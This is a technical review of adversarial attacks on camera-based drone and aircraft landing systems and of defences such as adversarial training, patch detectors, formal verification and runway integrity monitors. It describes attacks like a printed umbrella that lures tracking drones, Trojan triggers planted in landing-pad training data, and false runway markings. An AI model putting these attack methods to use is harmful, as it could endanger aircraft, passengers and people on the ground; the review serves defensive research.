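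*FlyTrap* (2025) is a physical attack that worked on commercially available drones designed to follow a person at a set distance. The attacker carries an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracking software register the person as moving away, so the drone flies closer. According to Flaherty, in *Adversarial umbrella UAV attack*, the researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tested it on two DJI models and one from HoverAir. They could draw the drones close enough to catch them with a net gun or make them crash. They reported the weakness to the manufacturers.

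If a tracker judges distance by apparent size, this resembles the error caused by a wrong runway width in the database. On an approach, that error alone would not move an aircraft off the centreline.

*FlyTrap* is the clearest evidence here that a printed pattern can control a flying machine in a real closed-loop test. But conditions were much easier for the attacker than they would be on a landing approach, because the drone was near its target and the attacker could keep the pattern in view. The tracker also relied only on a picture of the person, whereas a landing system has the runway's dimensions on record.

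### Triggers hidden in the training data

An adversarial patch exploits a weakness that a network already has. In a Trojan attack, the attacker creates the weakness by adding a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images and giving those images wrong labels. The network then works normally unless an image contains the trigger.

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, tested a Trojan attack on a network that recognises landing pads for drones and air taxis. They filmed pads from a drone, collected more than 5,000 images, and put triggers into 30 per cent of the training images. The network correctly classified 96.4 per cent of clean test images but only 73.3 per cent of those with triggers.

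Ahmari and colleagues inserted the triggers digitally and tested the network on still images, so they did not show that a printed trigger on a real pad would divert a drone in flight. They also tested only one share of altered training images, 30 per cent, and anyone who can change that much of the training data already has great influence over the network.

A Trojan attack on a landing system requires access to both the training data and the scene at the airport. Companies that train on their own images can control who handles them, but those that download a finished runway detector, or images collected by others, risk a Trojan that tests on clean images will not reveal.

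### What printing and distance take away

Many patterns are designed and tested only in digital images, which makes them seem more effective than they would be when printed. Biton and colleagues observed this with stickers on household objects, and two 2026 studies examined it from the air.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed white-box patterns to hide cars from an overhead detector. In digital images, patterns laid on the ground around the car worked best, lowering the detector's score by 85.5 per cent on average. Among printed patterns, those on the car's roof worked better because they stayed visible more consistently. Simulating weather during the design did not reliably improve the patterns' performance outdoors. A digital test may therefore mislead people about which threats to prepare for and how strong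 they are.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed their decals around physical limits from the start. They measured which colours their printer could reproduce, restricted the pattern to the flat surface of a vehicle, and removed detail too fine for the camera to see from the air. Restricting the colours made the attack stronger against three of six segmentation networks.

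They also compared every pattern with a control pattern of the same size. Without this control, the success rates against object detectors would have looked much higher, because most of the effect came from sticking any object to the vehicle, whatever its pattern. A runway experiment would need a similar control, such as an ordinary repair of the same size.

In simulation, the attack transferred successfully 12.1 per cent of the time. A physical test with printed patterns found no effect, but it could rule out only rates above 13.3 per cent, so it does not contradict the simulation. Earlier overhead tests, which Shrestha and colleagues review, had mixed results. One team reported that its patches worked on real cars, while another concluded that the attack was much harder to carry out than previous work had suggested.

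Fine detail survives even less well on a landing approach. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. In the earlier example, with the aircraft 60 metres up, a pixel at the threshold covers 0.42 metres across the runway. Along the runway, the shallow view stretches this to

Z² / (f × h) = 6 metres

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels and h the height. An intricate printed pattern would blur into a few grey pixels at this range. Larger markings would still be visible, as the real ones have to be, so the blurring gives no protection against a false line that resembles a runway edge.

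### From a traffic lane to a runway

In both the road tests and a landing, misreading the position of one of the two side lines shifts the path by half the error, and the vehicle's movement changes the camera's next image.

An airliner on a runway has much more room to drift than a car does in its lane. A car on a motorway has to move only 0.735 metres to touch the lane line. If an airliner's outer wheels are 6 metres from its middle, it has 16.5 metres to spare on each side when it is on the centreline of a 45-metre-wide runway, about 22 times as much. To move it that far by misreading one edge, the system would have to place that edge 33 metres too far out, and the runway would appear to be 78 metres wide. Smaller errors can still be dangerous on a narrow runway, or when a crosswind pushes the aircraft in the same direction.

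The attacks on lane detectors had to succeed within 2.5 seconds, but an approaching aircraft may have the runway in view for a minute or more. A false marking would have to keep misleading the network for much longer, though a lasting bias would also have time to move the aircraft. On the ground, the aircraft also travels several times faster than the cars in these tests.

A landing system also has detailed map data for the selected runway in advance. Driver-assistance systems of that period generally had no such map of the lane lines, and Sato and colleagues proposed one mainly as a future check. A marking that contradicts the runway data should be easier to detect, provided the software compares the two.

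Anyone can reach a public road at night, but a busy airport has fences and staff who inspect the runway. A false marking there would have to go unnoticed by the inspectors and every crew that used the runway. Small airfields without radio landing equipment, where vision-based landing would be most useful, are often less closely watched.

Supervision matters at least as much. Tesla's response to the sticker attack assumed an attentive driver, but an aircraft without a pilot has nobody on board to fill that role.

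## How far can the vision model itself be hardened?

The attacks on cars and drones exploited weaknesses in the neural networks themselves, so an obvious remedy is to build networks that are harder to mislead. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviews 237 papers on this subject. Of these, 115 dealt mainly with defences, but only 33 of those concerned autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, and the rest concerned general image recognition. One of the review's criteria for a defence is whether it can cope with new kinds of attack. This is especially important for a landing system, because its designers will not know in advance what someone might paint or project onto a runway.

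### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers. Adversarial training reduces the loss under attack:

minimise over θ the average of: max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Here x is a training image, y the correct answer and f the network with weights θ. The change to the image is δ, and Δ is the set of permitted changes. Training alternates between two steps. An attack algorithm searches Δ for the change that most increases the loss with the current weights, and the software then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image.

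The network learns to resist only the changes in Δ, the set used in training. Δ commonly lets every pixel change by a few grey levels, for example 8 on a scale of 255. White paint on dark asphalt can change a pixel by 100 levels or more, so training on such small changes gives no particular reason to expect protection against it. Designers can add patches or painted lines to Δ, but then they have to guess what these will look like.

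A second weakness is that nobody can calculate the exact worst change for a large network, so training uses the worst change that the attack algorithm finds. The network may learn to resist that algorithm but remain vulnerable to a better one. Adversarial training also takes longer, because the software has to calculate an attack for every image at every step, and it often makes the network somewhat less accurate on clean images. A related problem arose in the attempts to repair TaxiNet, where extra images of one difficult spot made the network worse overall.

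### Shared training at Lancaster

Li and colleagues, at Lancaster University, adapted adversarial training to runway images. They combined it with federated learning, in which several participants, called clients, train copies of one network on their own images. The clients send only their updated weights to a central server, which averages them:

φ = Σ (nₘ / n) φₘ

where φₘ are the weights from client m, nₘ is the number of its images and n is the total. Airlines or manufacturers could use this method to train a shared runway detector without giving each other their flight recordings. In the experiment, the clients were five groups of 2,800 images, all from the first LARD dataset.

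The team started with a large network of 307 million weights and first trained it on 35,000 road images, on the grounds that traffic lanes look similar to runways. The clients then kept these weights fixed. After each main operation in the network, they inserted a scale γ and a shift β:

new value = γ × old value + β

Training only the scales, the shifts and the output layer reduced the number of trainable weights across the five clients from 1,535 million to 7.4 million, so the clients had far less to send to the server. The software can merge the scales and shifts into the fixed weights afterwards, so the finished network is no larger.

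Clean and attacked images also need different treatment inside the network. Many networks normalise their internal values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. Attacked images produce values with a different mean and spread, so statistics pooled from both groups fit neither well. Li and colleagues used ordinary batch normalisation for clean images and, for attacked ones, a variant that switches at random between normalisation methods. In a separate comparison, this combination had an average error of 23.4 per cent under attack, compared with 27.5 per cent using batch normalisation for both groups. Training also paired each clean image with an attacked copy and penalised differences between the network's internal values for the two.

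The team removed parts of the method in turn to see what each contributed. The table gives the average error under attack.

| Version of the network | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| No protective measures | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| Federated training only | 44.2% | 50.7% |
| Paired clean and attacked images only | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| Both | 21.5% | 29.5% |
| Both, training only scales, shifts and output layer | 21.4% | 29.0% |

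Training on attacked images helped most, as expected. The benefit of federated training is more surprising, because averaging separately trained networks does not usually beat training one network on all the images. Li and colleagues do not say whether the versions without federated training used all 14,000 images or only one client's share. If those versions used one share, federated training may have helped only because it used five times as many images.

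The finished network was only slightly less accurate under attack than on clean images, but the attacks were the same digital ones used in training. The team did not test physical patterns or an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to get around it. Li and colleagues also do not say whether they calculated the test attacks on the finished network or on an unprotected one, which would make the test easier. They do not explain how the finished network chooses which normalisation to apply to a new camera image, which has no label showing whether someone has tampered with the scene.

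Federated learning creates its own risk because the server never receives the training images. A client could train on altered images, either deliberately or because someone had tampered with them, and pass on a hidden weakness like those in the Trojan experiments. Li and colleagues acknowledge this danger but did not test a client with altered data.

### Finding a patch and covering it

An adversarial patch leaves most of the picture intact, so software could try to find the patch, cover it and run the network again. Mu (2024) tested this idea on road video in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*. The method, ADAV, compares the detector's output for each frame with its output half a second earlier. Ordinary traffic changes only slightly in that time, but a patch that makes the detector miss everything changes the output abruptly.

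If the difference exceeds a set limit, the software calculates how much each pixel contributed to it. It adds up these contributions in 20-by-20-pixel squares, uses a neutral colour to cover the squares with unusually high totals, and runs the detector again.

Mu scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects in the right places. Patches lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.22, and ADAV raised it to 0.36, recovering a little over half of the loss. On clean video, ADAV lowered the score by 0.02. It also slowed processing from 63 frames a second to 56 on clean video and 20 on attacked video. ADAV flagged 95 per cent of the frames with large patches but only 52 per cent of those with smaller ones. The test was small, using 100 videos into which Mu had inserted the patches digitally.

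The method needs a clean frame from half a second earlier. A car may come upon a patch suddenly, but a pattern on a runway would be there from the moment the runway came into view and would grow gradually in the picture, so there would be no clean frame for comparison. A pattern that shifted one edge by a few metres would also change the output much less than a patch that makes every object vanish.

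Covering part of a runway image has a drawback too. In a 128-by-128-pixel cut-out like the one Daedalean uses, a single 20-by-20-pixel square could hide a whole runway corner. A system that needs all four corners would then have no measurement and would have to withdraw its guidance.

### Limiting the influence of one region

Unlike adversarial training, some patch defences guarantee a limit on how far a patch can shift the model's output. Suppose the software divides the picture into nine regions, estimates the aircraft's sideways position separately from each, and takes the median. If a patch can touch at most four regions, at least five estimates are unaffected, and the median must lie between the lowest and highest of the unaffected estimates. This holds whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

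Mu describes two published defences that use this principle to protect image classifiers and object detectors. PatchGuard runs a network several times on smaller parts of an image before it gives one certified answer. DetectorGuard adds a second network in which each internal value depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can affect only nearby values. DetectorGuard raises an alarm when this network and the main detector disagree, but it cannot correct the result, so a person has to take over.

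The guarantee requires a limit on the size of the patch, which is hard to set for a runway. A system like Daedalean's crops the picture to the runway, so the runway always fills much of it. A false line along one side could pass through most of the regions, and the median would then follow the false estimates.

Each region must also contain enough information for a sound estimate. A short piece of white line looks much the same whether it belongs to the runway edge, a taxiway or a false marking. The network needs the opposite edge or the threshold to tell them apart, and these may lie in other regions. Larger regions provide this context, but a patch of a given size touches a greater share of them.

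Repeated processing may also be too slow. The Daedalean prototype's detection network needed 1.4 seconds for one pass, so nine full passes would have taken more than 12 seconds. Smaller regions and newer computers would shorten that time considerably, but designers would still have to fit the extra work into the time available on an approach.

### Checking each detected line

Another defence leaves the detector unchanged and adds a second network to check its results. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, a February 2021 workshop paper by Xu, Ju and Wagner, applies this to traffic lanes. The second network only has to decide whether each detected line is real, without finding the lanes itself, so it can be very small, with three layers.

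The software fits a smooth curve to the detected line, takes a narrow strip of pixels across the curve at each point, and stacks the strips into a small upright picture. This removes bends and perspective, so real lane lines look alike. Xu and colleagues trained the checker on strips along real lines and along invented curves that started on a real line and drifted away from it.

They then attacked a lane detector called LaneNet. In one test the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, and in others could change the pixels in a small area without limit. In the adaptive versions, the attacker also altered the strip along the false line to mislead the checker.

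The checker caught 96 per cent of false lines when the attack made small changes to every pixel, 90 per cent when that attack was adaptive, and about 98 per cent or more in the patch tests. It increased processing time by about 10 per cent and rejected 4 to 5 per cent of real lines.

These results depend heavily on the false alarm rate. When Xu and colleagues allowed the checker to reject only 1 per cent of real lines, it missed 16 per cent of the false lines from the ordinary whole-picture attack, almost 50 per cent of those from the adaptive whole-picture attack, and 7 to 10 per cent of those from adaptive patches. If errors were independent, a landing system that rejected 5 per cent of real edges would lose at least one of the two edges in nearly 10 per cent of images. A filter can bridge isolated gaps, but not several in a row.

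The patch results are probably too favourable. The patches moved the detected lines only near the patch itself, so the team gave the checker the strip along the line the attacker intended instead of the line the detector reported. The intended line ran mostly over bare road, which should be easier to recognise as false. All the patches were digital, and the adaptive attack targeted the detector and the checker one after the other. An attacker who optimised against both at once might do better.

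A similar checker could examine the pavement along each runway edge. It would help most when the network reports an edge where nothing resembles one, which a small patch or a faint disturbance can cause. It could not tell a painted false line from the correct one, because a narrow strip of pavement shows only that a line is there.

### What a verifier proves

If a test finds no successful attack, a better attack may still exist. Formal verification tries to rule this out by covering every permitted change at once. An engineer defines a set of inputs, such as all versions of an image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. The engineer also defines which outputs count as failures, such as a cross-track error estimate that is off by more than 1 metre. The verification tool then either proves that no permitted input produces a failure or returns an input that does,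 called a counterexample.

Many tools work with ranges of values. Suppose an artificial neuron multiplies one pixel value by 2, subtracts another, and replaces any negative result with zero. If the first pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between

2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

The tool passes this range to the next layer and continues until it reaches the output. If the whole output range is acceptable, the proof is complete.

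Simple ranges quickly become too wide because they ignore how neurons' values depend on each other. If two neurons always carry the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the range calculation gives −1 to 1. The tool can correct this by splitting the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron's output is zero and one where it is positive. With n neurons there may be as many as 2ⁿ cases, so on a large network the tool can run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

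### Noise and brightness in an Airbus network

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, tried formal verification on a prototype Airbus network that recognises objects on a runway during taxiing. The network classifies greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. The images came from video Airbus recorded on 400 flights for its ATTOL project. The network has about 8,000 neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

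The team used Marabou, the tool from the TaxiNet study, to check three kinds of change to each of these 1,145 images. With noise, each pixel can vary independently within a limit. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, and a contrast change scales each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level.

The analysis reached its overall time limit of 80 hours on 48 images, which the team left out of the noise and brightness results. Marabou proved that 958 of the other 1,097 images kept their correct label under any brightness change of up to 0.5, which is half the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It proved only 235 of the 1,097 safe under noise of up to 0.05. In the contrast test, 839 of all 1,145 images were safe when differences from the grey level could grow or shrink by up to 50 per cent.

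Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The conclusion is sound, but the count of 235 images proved safe exaggerates the difference. At that noise level, Marabou found counterexamples for 325 images and apparently reached no answer for the remaining 537, many of which may be safe. The evidence is clearer at a noise level of 0.1, where Marabou found counterexamples for 829 images and proved only 14 safe.

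Noise also allows more freedom than a brightness change, because it has a separate value for each of the 1,024 pixels, while a brightness change is a single number. Elboher and colleagues find the brightness result reassuring because outdoor light is hard to predict. The noise result is more relevant to attacks, since an attacker can lighten one area of a scene and darken another. But real patterns rarely have a separate value for each pixel, and they can change a pixel by far more than 0.1.

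Verification was slow even for this small network. The team allowed up to 6 hours and 15 minutes for each check. They settled 59 per cent of the noise and brightness checks without running Marabou, because a proof for a large change also covers smaller ones, and a counterexample for a small change also applies to larger ones. The network identifies objects but does not measure position, and Airbus does not intend to use this version in its products.

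### Bounds for every camera position

Each of these proofs applies to one stored image and small changes to it, but an approaching aircraft's camera will capture images that nobody has stored. One way around this is to use geometry, since the appearance of a known runway depends on the aircraft's pose. NNLander-VeriF (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), a framework for verifying camera-based landing, uses this relationship. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) groups it with methods that divide a scene into regions from which the image looks the same, or that calculate a range of values for the image.

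The projection rule used earlier for runway edges comes from the 2023 paper on certified state estimation, also by Santa Cruz and Shoukry. That paper aims to certify the error in the estimated position. The January 2026 work develops this further, beginning with a generator that draws the runway markings in black and white for any camera pose. The generator is structured as a neural network, but its weights come from the camera's focal length and the dimensions of the markings, not from training.

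Santa Cruz and colleagues use the generated pictures to train a second network that estimates the pose. They then test it at a grid of poses and calculate a limit for all the poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

- ε is the largest error at any grid point.
- η is the spacing of the grid.
- δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same picture.
- L₁ limits how quickly the picture can change with the pose.
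- L₂ limits how quickly the estimate can change with the picture.

The argument is that every pose is close to one the team has tested. Moving from the tested pose to the actual one changes the picture by a limited amount, which changes the estimate by a limited amount. Adding these changes to the largest tested error gives the bound.

The team applied the method to runway markings scaled down to 30 by 10 centimetres and viewed from 1.2 to 4 metres away. The grid contained about 5.8 million poses. The largest position error was 1.96 metres, and the certified bound was 2.03 metres, nearly seven times the length of the markings. The rotation bound was 31 degrees. Even if correct, these bounds are far too loose to guide a landing.

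The median error was much smaller, at about 13 centimetres. Conventional software that matches points in the image to points on the runway was often more accurate. One of the best versions had a median error of 2.3 centimetres, but it gave no usable answer for about 11 per cent of the poses, whereas the certified network always gave one. To keep L₂ small, the team penalised steep responses during training and limited the size of the weights, which may have reduced the network's accuracy.

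There are two reasons to doubt the calculation. Santa Cruz and colleagues use L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.3976. If the product of these limits were correct, moving the camera by 1 metre could change the estimate by at most 40 centimetres, but an accurate estimate must change by almost the full metre. Also, pixels in a black-and-white picture switch abruptly from one value to the other as the camera moves, so strictly speaking there is no finite L₁. The team does not resolve either problem, and the bound needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

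The method allows for some interference. If up to n pixels differ from the ideal picture, the bound grows by L₂√n, wherever those pixels are. This allowance could in principle cover a small false mark of any shape, but Santa Cruz and colleagues state that it does not cover a large object hiding the target or a general change in lighting.

For scenes with other objects, the method divides the possible poses into small groups. For each group, the software keeps only the parts of the picture where the markings could appear and blanks out the rest. In a test with a real camera and 27 groups, this removed the background and left the runway markings. A false line right beside the true edge would be harder to remove, because it could lie where the edge would appear from a slightly different position. If too many of the false line's pixels remained, the guarantee would no longer apply.

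### A search for the worst roll and contrast

Verification is even harder when a large network is only one part of the system, as in the landing pipeline examined in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, an Airbus study from August 2026. The researchers search for the camera roll and contrast that cause the largest position error instead of attempting a proof.

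The search divides the range of possible values into boxes and tests a point in each. It keeps subdividing only the boxes that could still contain the worst case. In tests with up to 15 degrees of roll either way, it narrowed the range to less than a fifth of the original within ten rounds.

A standard white-box attack, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that increases the error, did no better than random sampling. It kept getting stuck at minor peaks because the error rises and falls irregularly as the image rotates. As with the black lines in CARLA, a weak search made the system look more robust than it was.

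The researchers counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. Within about 2,600 metres of the runway, searching a roll range of around 15 degrees was enough to cause failures in more than 90 per cent of images. Further away, the range had to be about 30 degrees. But the researchers recorded an error of 5,000 metres whenever the network lost the runway, so the failures include missed detections as well as wrong positions. The 1,000-metre limit is also far too wide to show whether an aircraft would stay on the centreline. Even with no added disturbance, the median error was about 200 metres in a test on 1,000 images.

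The researchers overstate their result when they describe the roll angles at which the search found no failure as a zone of guaranteed robustness. The search is mathematically guaranteed to reach the worst case if it runs indefinitely and the network keeps selecting the same candidate runway. A search that stops after a few seconds proves nothing about the values it has not tested. The researchers plan to use formal verification on the remaining boxes. They left out patches because a local pattern does not represent the camera's movement.

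### Writing down a false line

A robustness proof covers only the changes specified in it, such as small changes to each pixel or a range of camera poses. False markings are hard to specify this way. A per-pixel limit loose enough to allow white paint on dark asphalt would also allow the real runway to disappear, and no network could pass that test. A limit on the number of changed pixels has the same problem once it is large enough to allow a long line.

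Simple cases allow a narrower description. A straight stripe of even brightness can be described with a few numbers for its position, direction, length, width and brightness. A generator like the one by Santa Cruz and colleagues could draw the stripe as an additional shape, and a verifier could check a range of values for each number. But the proof would not cover a curved, broken or worn stripe, or a patch with an irregular pattern. For projected light, the description would also have to include daylight, pavement reflectance and camera exposure.

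Neither training nor proof can enable a vision model to distinguish between positions that produce the same image. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore require poses that produce the same image to lie close together. If someone altered a runway so that the view from the centreline matched the normal view from several metres to one side, a network using only that image would have to be wrong in one of the two cases, and a verifier would correctly report a counterexample. To tell the positions apart, the landing system would need information from outside the image, such as the aircraft's earlier track or a reading from another instrument.

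## Can the landing system tell that its own estimate is wrong?

A landing system has data on the shape and size of the runway it is approaching. If the corners it measures in an image do not fit that runway from any possible position, at least one measurement must be wrong. An integrity monitor is a check that warns when a navigation estimate should not be trusted. Satellite receivers have long had one that compares measurements with each other, and in 2025 researchers at Stanford University and Acubed adapted it to camera-based landing.

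### Corners with error estimates

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts with a 224-by-224-pixel image containing the whole runway. For each of the four runway corners, a neural network scores every cell of a coarse grid. The software turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the cell positions. If one cell has a weight of 0.75 and its neighbour 0.25, the estimated corner lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second, so the estimate can be finer than the grid.

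This averaging could produce a wrong estimate if a false marking looked like a second corner. A network that gave the real and false corners equal weight would output a point halfway between them, where there is no corner.

The network also predicts a standard deviation, σ, for each coordinate. The training loss penalizes a large error less when the predicted σ is large, but it also penalizes large values of σ. The loss is lowest when the predicted uncertainties match the real errors.

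The software then searches for the pose that best explains the measured corners. For each candidate pose, it calculates where the four corners should appear and adds up the weighted squared residuals:

Q = Σ (measured − predicted)² / σ²

The sum covers both coordinates of each of the four corners, and the system chooses the pose with the smallest Q. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 2 pixels counts a quarter as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 pixel.

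Valentin and colleagues trained the network on 10,093 images from the first LARD dataset and tested it on 1,261 others. The mean error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels with three standard networks as the base. A more conventional output stage on the same three networks gave errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. All versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

The predicted uncertainties were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest widening them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use, arguing that slightly overstated uncertainties keep the monitor more sensitive to faults. But increasing every σ by 20 per cent divides Q by 1.44, so the monitor raises fewer alarms and misses more faults.

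The accuracy and calibration may also look better than they would at a new airport, because the team split the images into sets at random. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that LARD images of the same runway are too similar for a random split, so they keep all the images of a runway in the same set.

### Eight measurements and six unknowns

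Satellite receivers use receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and clock error. With a fifth, it can check whether all five measurements agree.

Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns. Fitting the pose uses up six of the eight measurements, which leaves two for checking. If the network's errors follow the bell-shaped distributions it predicts, the smallest Q follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that Q exceeds a value q without any fault is then

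P(Q > q) = e^(−q/2)

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per image sets the alarm threshold at q = 13.8, but this rate may still be too high. The Daedalean prototype would process about 270 images between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway threshold. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 24 per cent. Lowering the rate to 1 in 100,000 raises the alarm threshold to 23.0, but larger faults can then go undetected.

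Valentin and colleagues' network sometimes placed the far end of the runway much too close, and they tested the monitor on this mistake. They introduced a 184-metre error into every test image, and the resulting Q values were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the method works for large errors. But they report no detection rate and did not test smaller errors or a shifted side edge.

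The printed algorithm also has an error in its decision rule, which would affect anyone who implements it as written. It rejects an image when the chi-square probability density is above a limit, so it would reject good images and accept bad ones. The accompanying text gives the correct rule, which is to reject an image when Q is too large.

### One displaced edge

In the earlier example, the aircraft is on the centreline, 60 metres up and 845 metres from the threshold. The network places the runway's right edge 5 metres too far out, which moves both right-hand corners.

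The four-corner test would probably miss this. If the runway is 3,000 metres long, the camera is level with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the best-fitting pose is about 7 metres too low, 85 metres too close to the runway and just over 2 metres to the left. From there, a 45-metre-wide runway looks almost exactly like the misread one. Only the length doesn't match, and because the far end is so small in the image, the error is about 1 pixel at each far corner. This adds only about 2 to Q, so the monitor would raise an alarm in roughly 2 per cent of images.

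The test becomes more powerful if another instrument supplies part of the pose, because fewer unknowns leave more measurements to check the estimate. The table shows the same calculation, assuming the supplied values are exact.

| Supplied by another instrument | Measurements left for checking | Threshold for 0.1% false alarms | Amount the displaced edge adds to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 13.8 | about 2 |
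| Roll, pitch and heading | 5 | 20.5 | about 13 |
| Height | 3 | 16.3 | about 57 |
| All four | 6 | 22.5 | about 65 |

Height helps most, although it adds only one measurement for checking. Without it, the software can explain a wider runway by placing the aircraft lower and closer. With it, the software can calculate the width directly from the slopes of the two edges:

W = h(sR − sL) = 60 × (0.458 + 0.375) = 50 metres

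The calculated runway width is 50 metres and the published width is 45, so there must be a fault. This check only works if the height is accurate. If the altimeter read 54 metres instead of 60, the calculated width would be exactly 45 metres and the check would miss the fault. The 5-metre error covers about 12 pixels at 845 metres but only 2 at 5 kilometres, so the check is weakest early in the approach, when the aircraft has the most time to correct its path.

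If both edges move 5 metres to the right, the sideways error doubles, but the width stays at 45 metres and the test detects no fault. When all four corners move together, they fit a real runway 5 metres to one side, so Q does not change. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pixel errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit perfectly and the fault is undetectable.

Residual tests therefore catch errors that contradict each other, but not a false runway whose features all agree. Creating one would be much harder than misleading the network about one edge. The false pattern would have to make both edges appear shifted by the same distance, and the network would have to ignore the real edges. If the system also measured the centreline and threshold markings, the pattern would have to shift those too.

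### How large an error could pass

A fault may be present even when the residual test raises no alarm, so the same research group calculated how large the remaining error could be. In satellite navigation, this bound is called a protection level and is compared with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system must report that it is unavailable.

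Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate the bound separately for each component of the pose:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

- g is the pose error that the worst fault causes for each unit of mismatch it leaves in the residuals.
- λ is the largest mismatch that the test could still miss with the permitted probability.
- σ is the standard deviation of the pose component due to ordinary noise.
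- k is a multiplier set by the acceptable risk.

The first term dominates when a fault can move the pose a long way while leaving little trace, as the displaced edge does.

The team simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with 1 pixel of noise in each coordinate. With only the four corners, the bounds on sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 metres over the distances tested. The runway extends only 25 metres to either side of its centreline, so even the lowest bound is of little use for sideways guidance. At 2 kilometres, the bound on distance along the approach was more than 700 metres.

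When the aircraft's orientation was known, the sideways bound at 2 kilometres fell to about 2.5 metres and the height bound to about 6 metres. Adding keypoints along the runway edges also reduced the bound on distance, which at 1 kilometre fell from more than 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20. The bounds are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so four times as many points roughly halve them.

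These bounds hold only for the faults that the calculation includes. With four corners and an unknown orientation, it can include a fault in only one corner, because the remaining points must be enough to determine the pose, but a displaced edge moves two corners. With five or more points, the calculation can include faults in two of them, but any extra points on the displaced edge move too.

Bruvik and colleagues assume that each keypoint fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and say that no measured fault rates exist for keypoint networks. Under this assumption, two particular corners would fail together only once in 100 million images. Assuming independence is reasonable for unrelated mistakes, but a single false line can move every keypoint along an edge.

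Designers could treat the failure of a whole edge as one fault. To detect it, the system would have to determine the pose without any points from that edge. Points along the other edge are not enough, because they all lie on one line, and the camera could rotate around that line without changing where they appear in the image. Adding points on the painted centreline would solve this. They would also reveal the fault in the example without a height measurement, because the left edge would appear 22.5 metres from the centreline and the right edge 27.5 metres.

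### Matching the stored layout

Both the width check and the residual test rely on accurate runway data. Public databases are often several metres off, and Bougacha and colleagues note that the error can be larger after airport staff repaint the markings. A monitor using such data would need a margin of several metres, so it could miss a 5-metre displacement. A landing system therefore needs surveyed coordinates and a way to update them whenever the markings change.

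A system could also compare more of the picture with a stored map. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) describes software that does this for aircraft moving on the ground. The software aligns patches of the camera image with the map by minimising the difference in brightness. A compact marking, such as a painted number, fixes the aircraft's position in both directions, while a long painted line fixes only its sideways position because every part of the line looks the same.

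The researchers also point out that the calculation always finds a best match, even when every possible match is bad, so the software must recognise and discard bad matches. A false line parallel to the real edge might still match well, since it differs from the stored edge only in position. The system is more likely to detect the false line if it also checks that the runway number, threshold stripes and centreline all give the same position as that line.

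### A box that should contain the runway

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to add a safety margin to its output. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the first stage of a landing system, which draws a box around the runway. If the box cuts off a corner, the next stage cannot measure that corner.

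The method needs labelled calibration images that the network did not see in training. For each image and each side of the box, the software records how far the real runway extends beyond the predicted box. For each side, it then sorts these errors and picks a margin large enough for most of them. If the permitted failure rate is 30 per cent, each of the four sides gets a quarter of that, or 7.5 per cent. With 999 calibration images, the margin for each side is the 925th smallest error on that side.

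The software adds these margins to every new box. The guarantee is

P(the enlarged box contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted failure rate. It holds whatever the network's internal design and however its errors are distributed.

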